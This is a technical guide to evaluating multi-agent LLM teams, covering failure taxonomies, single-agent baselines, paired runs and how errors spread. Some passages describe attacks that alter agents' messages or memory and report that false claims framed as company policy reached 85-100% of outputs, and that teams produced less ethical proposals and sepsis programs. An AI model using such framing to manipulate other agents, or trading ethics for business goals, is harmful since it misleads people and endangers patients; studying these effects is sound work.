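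*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives separate rates for 13 of the 14 types. It presents them as rates for its own agents, but they may be reprinted from a later version of Cemri and colleagues' paper, so it is safer to treat them as illustrative. Repeated steps are the most common at 15.7%, followed by actions that contradict the agent's stated reasoning at 13.2%. Information withholding, which contributed to the trouble in Copenhagen, is the rarest at 0.8%. It may really be rare, but it is also hard to notice, because the annotator has to know that one agent had a fact and another needed it, whereas repeated steps are visible in the messages.

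Some failures do not fit the taxonomy. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied it to three cases in which agents estimated probabilities. Two fitted well, including one where the agents' criticism of one another suppressed a correct minority view. No single label described the third, in which the agents settled on a middle value to reach agreement.

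*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer taxonomy that focuses on communication and allows several labels per run, since failures often have several interacting causes. The taxonomy was built only from discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Such discussions are useful for finding types of failure, but they cannot show that a labelled behaviour is harmful, because it may be just as common when teams succeed. For example, Liu and colleagues found that agents tried to verify their work in more than 95% of runs, whatever the outcome. Evaluators should therefore also label some successful runs, preferably without knowing which runs succeeded.

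### Choosing between labels and scores

Labels are more useful for deciding what to repair, and scores are better for tracking a team over time. If the developer rewrites the flight agent's instructions and retention rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the agent's reports have become more complete. A count of labels may not reflect this improvement, because an annotator may give the same label to an agent that omits one fact and an agent that omits five. But a score can improve while the trip gets no better, for example if the flight agent starts reporting the departure time but still leaves out the landing time.

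They often work well in sequence. The evaluator reads a few dozen traces, labels the failures, and then defines a simple count for the most important one. For the trip-booking team, this count would be the share of runs in which the supervisor receives the landing time before it orders the hotel. A program can search the log for the time, so the measure is easy to repeat and needs no judge.

RIVER, the causal action graph and the automated version of Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy all depend on a language model's judgement. Breaking a large question into small ones probably helps, because deciding whether two sentences state the same fact is easier than rating a team's communication from 1 to 5, and a person can check the answer. But if the small decisions tend to be wrong in the same direction, averaging thousands of them does not remove the error. A judge that treats "arrives on Tuesday"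 as equivalent to "arrives on Tuesday at 00:35" would miss the crucial omission of the time in every run.

Agreement between judges is only partial evidence that their scores are reliable. Jiang and colleagues found correlations of 0.77 to 0.97 between three judges' convergence scores, but all three were Gemini models working from the same list of claims. The test did not show how much the scores would change if another model had split the text into claims differently. Judges can also share blind spots with one another or with the agents, just as agents built on similar models can.

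An evaluator who uses a model as a judge should keep the model's version and instructions fixed when comparing teams, and should check a sample of its decisions by hand. The sample should come from the evaluator's own team of agents, because a judge that works well on programming tasks may make mistakes about hotel dates. It should also include extra cases of any rare but serious failure, because a random sample may contain hardly any.

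## Comparing the team with a single agent

To judge whether the team was worth building, the evaluator needs a single-agent baseline, which is one agent given the same task, tools and budget as the team. The trip-booking team met every condition in 14 of 20 runs. If one agent using the same model succeeds in 16 of 20, the other three agents are probably a waste of money. If it succeeds in only 8, dividing the work may be helping, though with 20 runs each the difference could be due to chance.

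In practice, an evaluator can't match a single agent to a team in every respect. The single agent may use fewer tokens but take longer, for example. The evaluator has to choose what to hold equal, and that choice determines which question they can answer.

| What the evaluator holds equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model and tools | Does dividing the work help at all, whatever it costs? |
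| Model, tools and the team's own list of steps | Do separate agents help, or only the plan they follow? |
| Tokens or money | Is a team the best way to spend this budget? |
| Waiting time | Which gives the better result by the time the user needs it? |
| The task, given to the team's best member alone | Would the user lose anything if the developer removed the other agents? |

Money is a better measure than tokens when a team mixes models, because a token from a large model can cost many times as much as one from a small model. The AWS comparison used the same model and tools for the team and the single agent but did not hold waiting time equal, so its results show only whether dividing the work helped at all.

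### Five structures on six sets of tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. The latest version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and a set of tasks. The researchers ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, and eight of the nine on two more.

| Structure | How it works | Average turns | Success rate |
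|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate until they agree | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A supervisor directs three specialists and checks their work | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised team, but the specialists also message one another | 44.3 | 45.2% |

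Three of the four kinds of team did about as well as the single agent on average, but took roughly four to six times as many turns. These averages seem to cover only the four original sets of tasks, because the single agent's 46.6% is exactly its mean on those four. The results for each set of tasks differ far more. Some figures below are approximate because they come from the percentage changes in the paper.

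| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Working in a command line | 34% | 28% | 35% |

Financial research is easy to divide among agents because one can study news and regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the supervisor can combine their findings. Crafting an object, by contrast, usually takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and only the third agent did necessary work.

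Kim, Gu and colleagues report that every structure had the same budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, but this is inconsistent with other figures in the paper. The single agent's success per 1,000 tokens was about three times the centralised team's, although their success rates were almost equal, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The single agent was also limited to 10 steps, while the three debating agents could take 27 between them and the centralised team's specialists 45.

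It is therefore safer to assume that the study gave the teams and the single agent the same models and tools, but not necessarily the same budget. If the teams had a larger budget, their losses on crafting are more striking. Their gain on financial research is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from doing more work.

### What the regression can show

Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted a regression, an equation that predicts each configuration's success rate. It uses the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score on the task, and five coordination measures:

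- **Overhead:** the extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the single agent's turns.
- **Message density:** messages between agents per turn.
- **Redundancy:** how similar the agents' outputs are.
- **Efficiency:** the success rate divided by the relative number of turns. For the centralised team, this is 0.463 / (27.7 / 7.2) = 0.12.
- **Error amplification:** an estimate, from the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause.

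The equation also contains nine products of these factors, which allow the effect of one to depend on another. The full equation accounts for 37% of the variation among configurations that were not used to fit it. But an equation with only ability, tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%, so the coordination measures add very little to the prediction.

The equation identified the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations from the same sets of tasks. But for web research with three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid team would be best.

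Kim, Gu and colleagues mainly conclude that a team adds little once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. They base this on a regression in which the product of the single agent's score and the number of agents has a negative coefficient (−0.236, p = 0.004). However, the 260 configurations come from only six sets of tasks, and results on the same tasks are not independent. When Kim, Gu and colleagues allow for this, the p-value rises to 0.105.

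They still describe the conclusion as confirmed, citing a p-value of 0.004 from the stricter analysis, but that p-value belongs to a different term, the single agent's score by itself. That term's positive coefficient shows only that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. Some of the negative effect is built into the data, because the single agent's score is bound to predict itself better than it predicts a team's score. Trying a single agent first is sensible, but 45% is not a reliable cut-off. On office work, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, the decentralised team did slightly better, at 66%.

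### The amplification factors of 17.2 and 4.4

This paper is often cited for reporting that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Both figures are still in the latest version, but they refer to extra work in the traces, not to wrong answers the user receives. The single agent already failed on 53% of tasks, so a team could not give 17 times as many wrong answers.

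The paper has a separate measure for wrong results:

*task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate*

Kim, Gu and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table of structures give 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for the centralised team. These figures are the right ones for describing the user's results.

Error amplification in the traces did not significantly predict success (p = 0.66), and neither did its product with the number of tools (p = 0.33). Its product with the single agent's score was a significant predictor (p = 0.02), but not after correcting for testing 19 terms at once.

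This is not good evidence that errors passed between agents are harmless. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave each structure a single value for each coordination measure and used that value for every model and task. Five structures can differ from one another in at most four independent ways, so these data cannot separate the direct effects of five measures. To find out whether errors passed between agents spoil results, an evaluator would have to measure those errors in each run.

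### One agent following the team's steps

A team usually comes with a plan for dividing the work, and that plan may help even a single agent. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this by having one agent carry out a whole team's workflow. The agent plays each role in turn within one conversation, so it keeps everything from the earlier steps. Within each original team, all agents ran on the same model, which in most tests was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Two automatic methods designed the workflows, the existing AFlow and Xu and colleagues' own OneFlow, which favours fewer agents with longer instructions.

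On six tests of coding, mathematics and question answering, a single agent following AFlow's steps scored between 3.7 points below the team and 1 point above it. When following OneFlow's steps, the single agent equalled the team or beat it by less than a point.

The results also show that a weak baseline can exaggerate the benefit of using a team. On DROP, a reading test, GPT-4o-mini scored 66 when it answered directly, 83 as an AFlow team, and 81 as one agent following that team's steps. A developer who compared the team only with the direct answer would credit teamwork with all 17 points, although one agent gained 15 by following the same steps.

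The single agent was usually cheaper, by up to 63% on one test, because a model that continues a conversation can reuse its earlier processing of the text. But these savings are estimates that assume ideal reuse. When Xu and colleagues timed an open model, Qwen-3 8B, on coding problems, the single agent was about as fast as the team. With AFlow, the single agent took 53.5 seconds and the team took 55.0. With OneFlow, the single agent took 4.8 seconds and the team took 4.3.

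Most of these tests needed no tools, unlike booking a trip. The closest is TravelPlanner, whose trip-planning tasks require tools. There too, a single agent matched the team's success rate at lower cost.

Xu and colleagues also prove that a team and a single agent give the same results under certain conditions, including that every agent sees the whole history. The Copenhagen team does not meet this condition, because its hotel agent never saw the landing time. A single agent might therefore do better than the team on this trip, but it might do worse on a much longer task if the details it needs are hard to find in the history.

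### The team's best member

In a team built on one model, the agents differ only in their instructions and tools. The flight agent can't book a hotel, so testing it alone on the whole trip requires giving it the hotel tools too, which makes it an ordinary single-agent baseline. Comparing the team with its best member matters more when the team mixes models. If a mixed team succeeds 60% of the time and its strongest member alone succeeds 65% of the time, the user would be better off with that member, even though the team beats the average member's 45%.

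Neither Kim, Gu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues ran this test. The closest evidence in both papers is a comparison of mixed teams with teams or workflows built on one model. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. On average, the centralised teams scored 12.6 points below a team built only on the stronger model, and the decentralised teams scored 2 points above, a difference small enough to be chance. Their paper is inconsistent about one mixed Claude team, whose score of 42% is given as 1 point below the stronger model's team in one place and 10 points above it in another.

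Xu and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. On three tests the mixture scored 2 to 5 points below the best one-model workflow, and on the other three it was within half a point. These results give no reason to assume a mixed team will beat its best member, but they don't rule it out, because an automatic search designed this mixture and a careful developer might have found a better one.

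An evaluator can compare the team with a single agent by giving each of the team's models the whole task and all the tools. It is best to pick the strongest model on one set of tasks and compare it with the team on another, because the highest of several noisy scores is often partly due to luck.

### When a team gains on one outcome and loses on another

All the comparisons above use a single score. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. Ten tasks ask for a consulting proposal and are based on cases that US federal agencies brought against companies. One asks how to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans.

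The other two tasks are to write programs. One recommends news articles, and the most popular articles tend to be false. The other selects which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating fewer patients lowers costs but misses fatal cases.

The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
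|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the team scored higher than the single agent on business value but lower on ethics, so an evaluator who measured only one of these would choose based on which one it was. The team's higher business score may reflect a different trade-off rather than greater overall capability. On the sepsis task, a program that treats fewer patients lowers costs but misses more cases.

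Single agents also refused more of the consulting requests, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score and a low business score. When Shen and colleagues removed the refusals, the difference in ethics scores fell by only about a fifth, from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. Most of the ethics scores for proposals came from a language model, but people who rated 74 proposals without knowing their origin also gave the teams' proposals lower scores.

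The gap depends heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on two of the three kinds of task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini was a poor test because its agents often failed to format their emails correctly.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two software tasks with newer Claude models and a team of one manager and eight programmers. On the sepsis task, the team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's when both ran on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. The gap was 59 percentage points, compared with 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict the gap from the model's capability or from results on another task, and should repeat the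 comparison after changing the model or the task.

Srinivasan and colleagues chose a baseline worth copying. They ran the single agent in two versions, one with the plain task and one with two extra sentences that made it responsible for the safety of what it built. They judged the team against the range between the two versions' results, widened for statistical uncertainty. When they later put one of the team's programmers in charge of safety and had the manager write a safety document, they could compare the team with a single agent that had received a similar reminder. Likewise, if the trip-booking checker is told to confirm a bed for every night, the evaluator should also test a single agent with that instruction.

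### Are equal budgets fair to teams?

A developer might object that an equal budget defeats the purpose of a team, because a team that searches ten sources at once is supposed to use more computing to give the user a broader or faster answer. Kim, Gu and colleagues partly agree, noting that parallel agents may use more computing in total to reduce the wait, which can be worthwhile when speed matters more than cost.

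The objection justifies comparing at equal waiting time as well, but cost still matters because a developer could spend the same extra money on single agents. Suppose the trip-booking team succeeds in 70% of runs, costs €0.30 and takes 95 seconds, while a single agent succeeds in 60%, costs €0.10 and takes 140 seconds. The team is better if the traveller wants a more reliable or faster result and doesn't mind the higher price.

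For €0.30, however, the developer could have three single agents each plan the trip at the same time, then book only one of the plans. If the agents fail independently, at least one plan is good in 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of cases. The traveller's success rate would reach 94% only if a good plan were always chosen when one existed, and choosing at random would leave it at 60%. A simple program that checks the dates and prices might choose well here, for a small extra cost. For an open-ended research report, choosing the best of three may be almost as hard as writing one.

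A larger allowance may also make no difference to a single agent that stops as soon as it marks the task as finished. The evaluator should therefore record what each system spends, and try several ways for the single agent to use the extra money before concluding that only a team can use it well. Plotting success against cost and against waiting time shows where the team does better. If it does better only above €0.25 a trip, the developer can decide whether the improvement is worth the price.

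## Testing whether the interaction changes the user's result

Comparing a team with a single agent can show that the team is worth its price, but not which part of the agents' interaction makes the difference. Checking whether runs with more messages succeed more often can give a misleading answer, because a hard task can cause both more messages and more failures.

Suppose the trip-booking team handles 100 simple trips and 100 trips with connecting flights. On simple trips, the agents exchange about 6 messages and succeed 90% of the time. On trips with connections, they exchange about 14 and succeed 60% of the time. Within each group, runs with many messages succeed as often as runs with few. Over all 200 trips, runs with more messages fail more often, so a developer might limit the team to eight messages. The limit would not help on simple trips and would probably cause more failures on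 trips with connections.

Comparing runs of the same request controls for the request's difficulty, but a failure can also cause messages. If a hotel rejects a payment, for example, the hotel agent reports the problem, the supervisor replies and they try again. A regression like the one by Kim, Gu and colleagues can control for difficulty only as well as someone has measured it, and it can't show whether the messages or the failure came first. To find out whether an interaction affects the user's result, the evaluator has to change the interaction.

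### Paired runs

In a paired run, the evaluator runs the same task twice with one deliberate difference. There are three main things to change in a team:

| Change | Example for the trip-booking team | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's output | The flight agent reports a fare €100 too low | Does the team notice the error, or does it spoil the trip? |
| One channel | The hotel agent can read the flight agent's tool results | Does the hotel agent book the right nights when it can see the landing time? |
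| One instruction | The supervisor must ask for the landing time before ordering a room | Would asking have saved the trip? |

Everything else should stay the same, including the models, the prompts, the prices and the state of the booking system. The evaluator has to reset it between runs, or the first run might book the last cheap room. To change an output, the evaluator can use a small program between the agents to replace the message, so that the recipient sees nothing unusual.

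Because runs of the same task vary, the evaluator also needs some pairs with no change. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, September 2026) illustrates why, although its agents serve different users, unlike the trip-booking team. In one environment, the personal assistants of 4 to 16 people arrange a shared food order or booking, and one person makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

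Paliskara and colleagues took runs in which the final order had ignored the request and reran them with a possible remedy. When only a lead agent could complete the order, agents running on Claude Opus 5 respected the request in 47.4% of the reruns. Rerunning the same tasks with no change gave 45.5%, so this remedy added only about 2 points. Many of the original runs had failed partly by chance, so they often succeeded the second time even without a remedy. A different remedy, which blocked the order until the agent placing it had read all its messages, gave 73.1%, about 28 points more than the unchanged reruns.

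In the original traces, agents respected the request more often when they had read the message about it before ordering (56% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 19% to 36% when they had not). But the cases in which they read the message may have been easier. The remedy forced agents to read the messages, so its results are much better evidence that unread messages caused failures.

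### One misreported fare

Suppose an evaluator gives the trip-booking team 100 different trips. Each trip gets a clean run and an altered run in which the flight agent's report understates the fare by €100. The supervisor may then let the hotel agent spend too much, which would put the trip over budget. The evaluator checks success against the real charges, with these invented results:

| | Altered run succeeds | Altered run fails |
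|---|---|---|
| **Clean run succeeds** | 58 | 24 |
| **Clean run fails** | 3 | 15 |

The team succeeds in 58 + 24 = 82 clean runs and 58 + 3 = 61 altered runs, so the misreported fare costs 21 percentage points. Only the 27 trips with different results affect this estimate or its uncertainty:

*loss = (24 − 3) / 100 = 0.21*

*standard error = √(24 + 3 − (24 − 3)² / 100) / 100 = 0.048*

The 95% interval is the loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 12 to 30 points. If the evaluator had used different trips for the clean and altered runs and got the same success rates, the interval would have been about 9 to 33 points. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because each trip is compared with itself.

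The three trips that succeeded only with the wrong fare probably did so because of ordinary variation between runs. Some of the 24 losses probably have the same cause, so the evaluator should not attribute all of them to the wrong fare.

The estimate also depends on which trips are tested. If most of them cost far less than the budget, the team can stay within budget despite an extra €100, even if no agent notices the error. An evaluator who wants to know whether the checker catches wrong fares should include enough trips with tight budgets. The evaluator should also read the traces of the 58 pairs where both runs succeeded to see whether the checker did anything.

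A paired test measures the effect of an error when it happens, not how often it happens. If the flight agent misreports a fare by this much on 2% of trips, the error lowers overall success by about 0.4 points. The supervisor lacked the landing time in 5 of the 20 runs in the Copenhagen profile. If supplying it made those runs succeed as often as the others, overall success would rise by about 23 points, so that repair should come first.

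### How far a change spreads

An altered message can affect agents that the evaluator did not change directly. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) measured this with paired runs of a team that handles financial requests, such as transfers and investment advice. Seven specialist agents check each other's areas of concern, including fraud and risk, and a fixed rule rejects a request if a required specialist objects. All the specialists ran on GPT-4o-mini, and both runs in each pair started from the same database.

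For each agent, Rahman and colleagues score how much its output differs between the clean and altered runs. The score averages a rule-based comparison of numbers, names, wording and decisions with ratings from two language models. They then calculate:

*local harm = sum of the scores of the altered agents*

*global harm = sum of the scores of all agents in the run*

*amplification = global harm / local harm*

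Suppose the evaluator alters the flight agent's report and the scores are 0.3 for the flight agent, 0.2 for the supervisor, 0.1 for the hotel agent and 0 for the checker. Local harm is 0.3, global harm is 0.6 and amplification is 2.

The table shows the results without any defence. Impact is a separate score from 0 to 1 that depends partly on whether the team used the right account, kept the data intact and reported truthfully.

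| What Rahman and colleagues altered | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification | Impact, clean run | Impact, altered run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Several agents together | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Information that several agents share | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Agents or memory, with a delayed or lasting effect | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

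Rahman and colleagues conclude that altering a single agent produces the strongest amplification. This is partly because amplification is the total deviation divided by the deviation of the altered agents. If five agents each deviate by 0.2, amplification is 1.0 / 0.2 = 5 when the evaluator altered one of them and 1.0 / 0.6 = 1.7 when the evaluator altered three. The single-agent changes also had the lowest impact, so a high ratio does not reliably indicate a large loss for the user.

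Amplification can fall without the user's result improving. In one scenario, an altered financial analyst agent reported wrong stock prices. A defence that compared each agent's report with its tool results cut amplification from 3.44 to 1.52, but global harm stayed at 0.55. The ratio fell only because the altered agent's own deviation rose from 0.16 to 0.36. Impact rose slightly, from 0.05 to 0.07, and the team handled 78% of harmless requests properly with the defence, down from 100% without it.

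"Harm" is also a strong word for these scores, because two clean runs of the same request would differ in wording too. An evaluator using this method should calculate the same scores for pairs of clean runs and subtract them from the harm scores. The study's attack success rates, which range from 58% to 71% without a defence, can also include runs with a correct reply. They count any run in which the alteration took effect, nothing blocked it and the team gave a proper reply.

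### A model of how errors spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrow a model from the study of epidemics to predict how many agents will adopt a false claim. In each round, every agent reads messages from certain others. The model has two parameters. β is the chance that reading one message with the claim makes an agent adopt it, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. If *p* is an agent's present chance of having adopted it, then:

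*next p = (1 − δ) × p + (1 − p) × (chance that at least one message persuades the agent)*

If each message containing the claim independently has a β = 0.4 chance of persuading an agent that reads it, an agent that reads two such messages has a 1 − 0.6² = 64% chance of adopting the claim, and one that reads four has an 87% chance.

To fit the model, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counted how many agents had repeated it after each of five rounds. They did this 20 times for each structure.

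| Structure | β | δ | Typical error of the fit | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub with four other agents | 0.67 | 0.000 | 3 points | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 3 points | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 7 points | 82% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 points | 98% |

These fits are close, but each adjusts two parameters to match only four averages. A codeword is also easier to spread than a mistake, because agents have no reason to reject it. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs with real false instructions, the typical error rose to about 17 points. The structure alone doesn't predict what will happen, because the false instruction reached the final output in 42% of runs with CrewAI and nearly 100% with LangGraph, two frameworks with the same hub structure.

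Xie and colleagues also derive a warning rule, which predicts that an error will grow at first if β × ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ, the spectral radius, depends on how the channels connect. For five agents, it is 4 if every agent reads every other agent, 2 for a hub and 0 for a one-way chain. The rule therefore gives no warning for any one-way chain, although the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain they tested. It works for structures where messages can circulate, but an error can travel the length of a chain without circulating. Xie and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

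Their direct interventions are more useful to an evaluator than the model. Infection reached 100% in both hub frameworks when the hub received the false claim first, but only 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph when another agent received the same claim first. In the trip-booking team, an error that starts with the supervisor probably deserves more testing than one that starts with the hotel agent.

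The wording of the false claim also mattered. A plainly inserted claim rarely affected the final output in most settings, but when the message framed the claim as company policy, it affected the output in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. An evaluator who alters a fare should therefore write it in the flight agent's normal style, because a clumsy alteration could make the team look safer than it is, and an authoritative one could make it look less safe.

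They also report that errors do more harm the later they are corrected. Their measure counts the erroneous material agents produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if agents accepted every correction immediately. Testing whether delay harms the final result would require correcting the same error at different rounds and comparing the results.

### Do larger models make cascades worse?

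A cascade occurs when agents follow earlier agents' judgements instead of the evidence. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, argue that larger models make cascades worse because they give more persuasive reasons and defer more readily to confident ones. In their experiment, four agents with roles such as regulator and risk manager decided in turn on invented loan applications. Each agent read the earlier decisions, and the last agent's decision was final.

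Their main evidence is that agents using small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while agents using large models agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1%. But four competent agents that judge the same application independently will also agree, so agreement by itself does not show a cascade. To distinguish a cascade from independent agreement, the evaluator needs to know what each agent would have decided alone.

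Other results from Bajaj and colleagues suggest the opposite. They ran the four agents in all 24 possible orders. A strong cascade should make the order matter more, because the first agent's view decides the outcome. Approval rates varied by 59 percentage points across orders with small models and by about 21 with large ones. Elsewhere, the paper gives smaller ranges of roughly 28 and 14 points, but the larger models were still less sensitive to order. When the agents decided separately and a judge combined their answers, a 3-billion-parameter model approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all other applicants. A 70-billion-parameter model distinguished between applicants better, with approval rates rising from 75% to 90% as credit scores increased.

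The claim that larger models worsen cascades is therefore not established, and all the models in this experiment date from 2024. To test it more directly, an evaluator could run a paired test, reversing the first agent's decision, leaving the application unchanged, and counting how often the final decision also reverses. More frequent reversals with larger models, after allowing for how often unchanged reruns differ, would support the claim.

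### Following the majority or a leader

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team follows its majority when the majority is wrong. Seven agents searched popular news sources, three checked specialist sources, and a summary agent decided whether a story was true. The story was always false, but it had authoritative-looking sources and high engagement. After five rounds, the summary agent called it true in six of ten runs.

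Huang and colleagues suggest that the summary agent conformed to a false majority, but their table does not fit this explanation well. In four of the six wrong runs, more agents had called the story fake than true. Excluding one tied run, the summary agent's verdict matched the more common view in only four of nine runs. It may instead have responded to the popularity of the sources, or judged badly.

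Every run in this experiment had seven fast agents and three careful ones, so the results cannot be compared with those from a different majority. An evaluator could rerun it on the same evidence with three fast agents and seven careful ones, or keep the original group and remove the engagement figures. If reversing the majority altered the verdict, the majority would matter. If only removing the engagement figures altered it, the developer should change how the summary agent treats popular sources.

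Huang and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to this design. Analysts who favour slowing down a faulty phone argue with engineers who correctly favour a software repair. Huang and colleagues vary which group is larger and which remedy the moderator supports at the start. They report that the majority often prevailed, even against the moderator's initial view. But in at least two runs where the analysts were the majority and the moderator initially agreed with them, the moderator finally chose the repair.

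They also report that once a message marked one agent as an authority, agents later in the process abandoned plans that met the required standards in favour of that agent's position. This is plausible and easy to test in a particular team. The evaluator can send the trip-booking checker the same wrong hotel dates, labelled either as the hotel agent's proposal or as the supervisor's decision, and compare how often it objects in each case.

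### Cutting a channel or changing an instruction

Paliskara and colleagues' largest test of channels and instructions uses a simulated clinic with no free appointments. Urgent patients call during the morning, and a run succeeds for a patient if the clinic books them by their deadline and finds a new time for whoever loses an appointment. Either one coordinator handles all the callers, or each caller has a separate agent, with 17 to 52 agents in total. A patient's urgent details arrive in one call in half of the scenarios, and over two to five calls, sometimes from different people, in the other half.

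| Model | One call: separate agents | One call: coordinator | Several calls: separate agents | Several calls: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 88.7% | 44.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 96.8% | 56.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6% | 89.9% | 44.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5% | 92.1% | 67.9% | 76.3% |

For Sonnet and the two GPT models, the gap between separate agents and the coordinator is 4 points or less when the details arrive together, and between 15 and 36 points when they don't. Dividing the information seems to cause most of the gap for these models. For Opus and Qwen, the gap is about the same in both cases, so it must have some other cause.

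The separate agents in this table could message one another, and removing that ability did not generally make their results worse. In the runs that allow a comparison, Opus agents succeeded 69.5% of the time with messaging and 81.0% without it. Without messaging, Qwen agents did 4.4 points better and GPT-5.6-terra agents did 3.2 points worse. The terra comparison is less reliable because the test software shut down many of its silent agents after they gave five empty replies in a row.

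The silent Opus agents still shared the patients' notes and the calendar, so this result doesn't mean they did better without information. In another environment, where agents for different researchers share a computing budget, silent Opus teams reached 7% of the best possible score, compared with 30% for teams that could message and 64% for the coordinator. A developer therefore has to test each channel in the team's own setting.

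For Opus, the clinic's failures often had causes other than poor communication. When details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had every urgent fact by the end of the run for 80% of the patients whom the team failed. The agent acting for the patient had them all at its last action in 57% of cases. More messages would not have helped these agents, which tended to book a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

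Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent three instructions: don't send an urgent patient to anything other than a same-day appointment, act on information even if another caller supplies it, and book the appointment before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet. The coordinator scored 84.3% with Opus and 74.2% with Sonnet, but apparently without the new instructions, so these figures don't show that separate agents do better than a coordinator when both have the instructions.

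Because the three instructions changed together, the overall gain does not show which one mattered. Two other combinations of instructions help separate their effects. All three combinations included the rule about same-day appointments, and Opus's results were almost the same with each, between 93.8% and 95.4%. Sonnet's success rate fell from 91.8% to 82.9% when the instruction to act on other callers' information was replaced with one to look once and then act. This fits the earlier evidence that Sonnet's agents, unlike Opus's, often lacked a patient's facts.

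The trip-booking team can also divide facts badly or fail to act on them, but some of the clinic's difficulty may arise because each agent represents its own patient.

### Reading interaction and outcome together

Interaction and outcome can each be good or bad, which gives four cases. The evaluator first has to decide what counts as good interaction. For the Copenhagen request, good interaction might mean that the supervisor learns the landing time before ordering the hotel. The table shows the 20 runs from the team's profile, again on the assumption that no run succeeded without the landing time.

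| Interaction | Outcome | Runs | Likely reading | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 14 | The interaction may be helping, or the task may be easy | Remove the channel or message and see whether success falls |
| Good | Bad | 1 | The information arrived, but nobody used it properly | Change the deciding agent's instructions, tools or model |
| Bad | Good | 0 | The team was lucky, had another source of information, or moved the harm elsewhere | Try harder tasks and check the side effects |
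| Bad | Bad | 5 | The poor interaction may have caused the failure | Repair it in a paired run and see whether success rises |

A team with good interaction and a good outcome may still do better with less communication, as the Opus agents in the clinic did after losing a channel. If removing a message makes no difference over many trips, the developer can leave it out and save its cost. Before removing a checker, the evaluator should include some trips with planted errors, since ordinary trips may contain no errors for it to catch.

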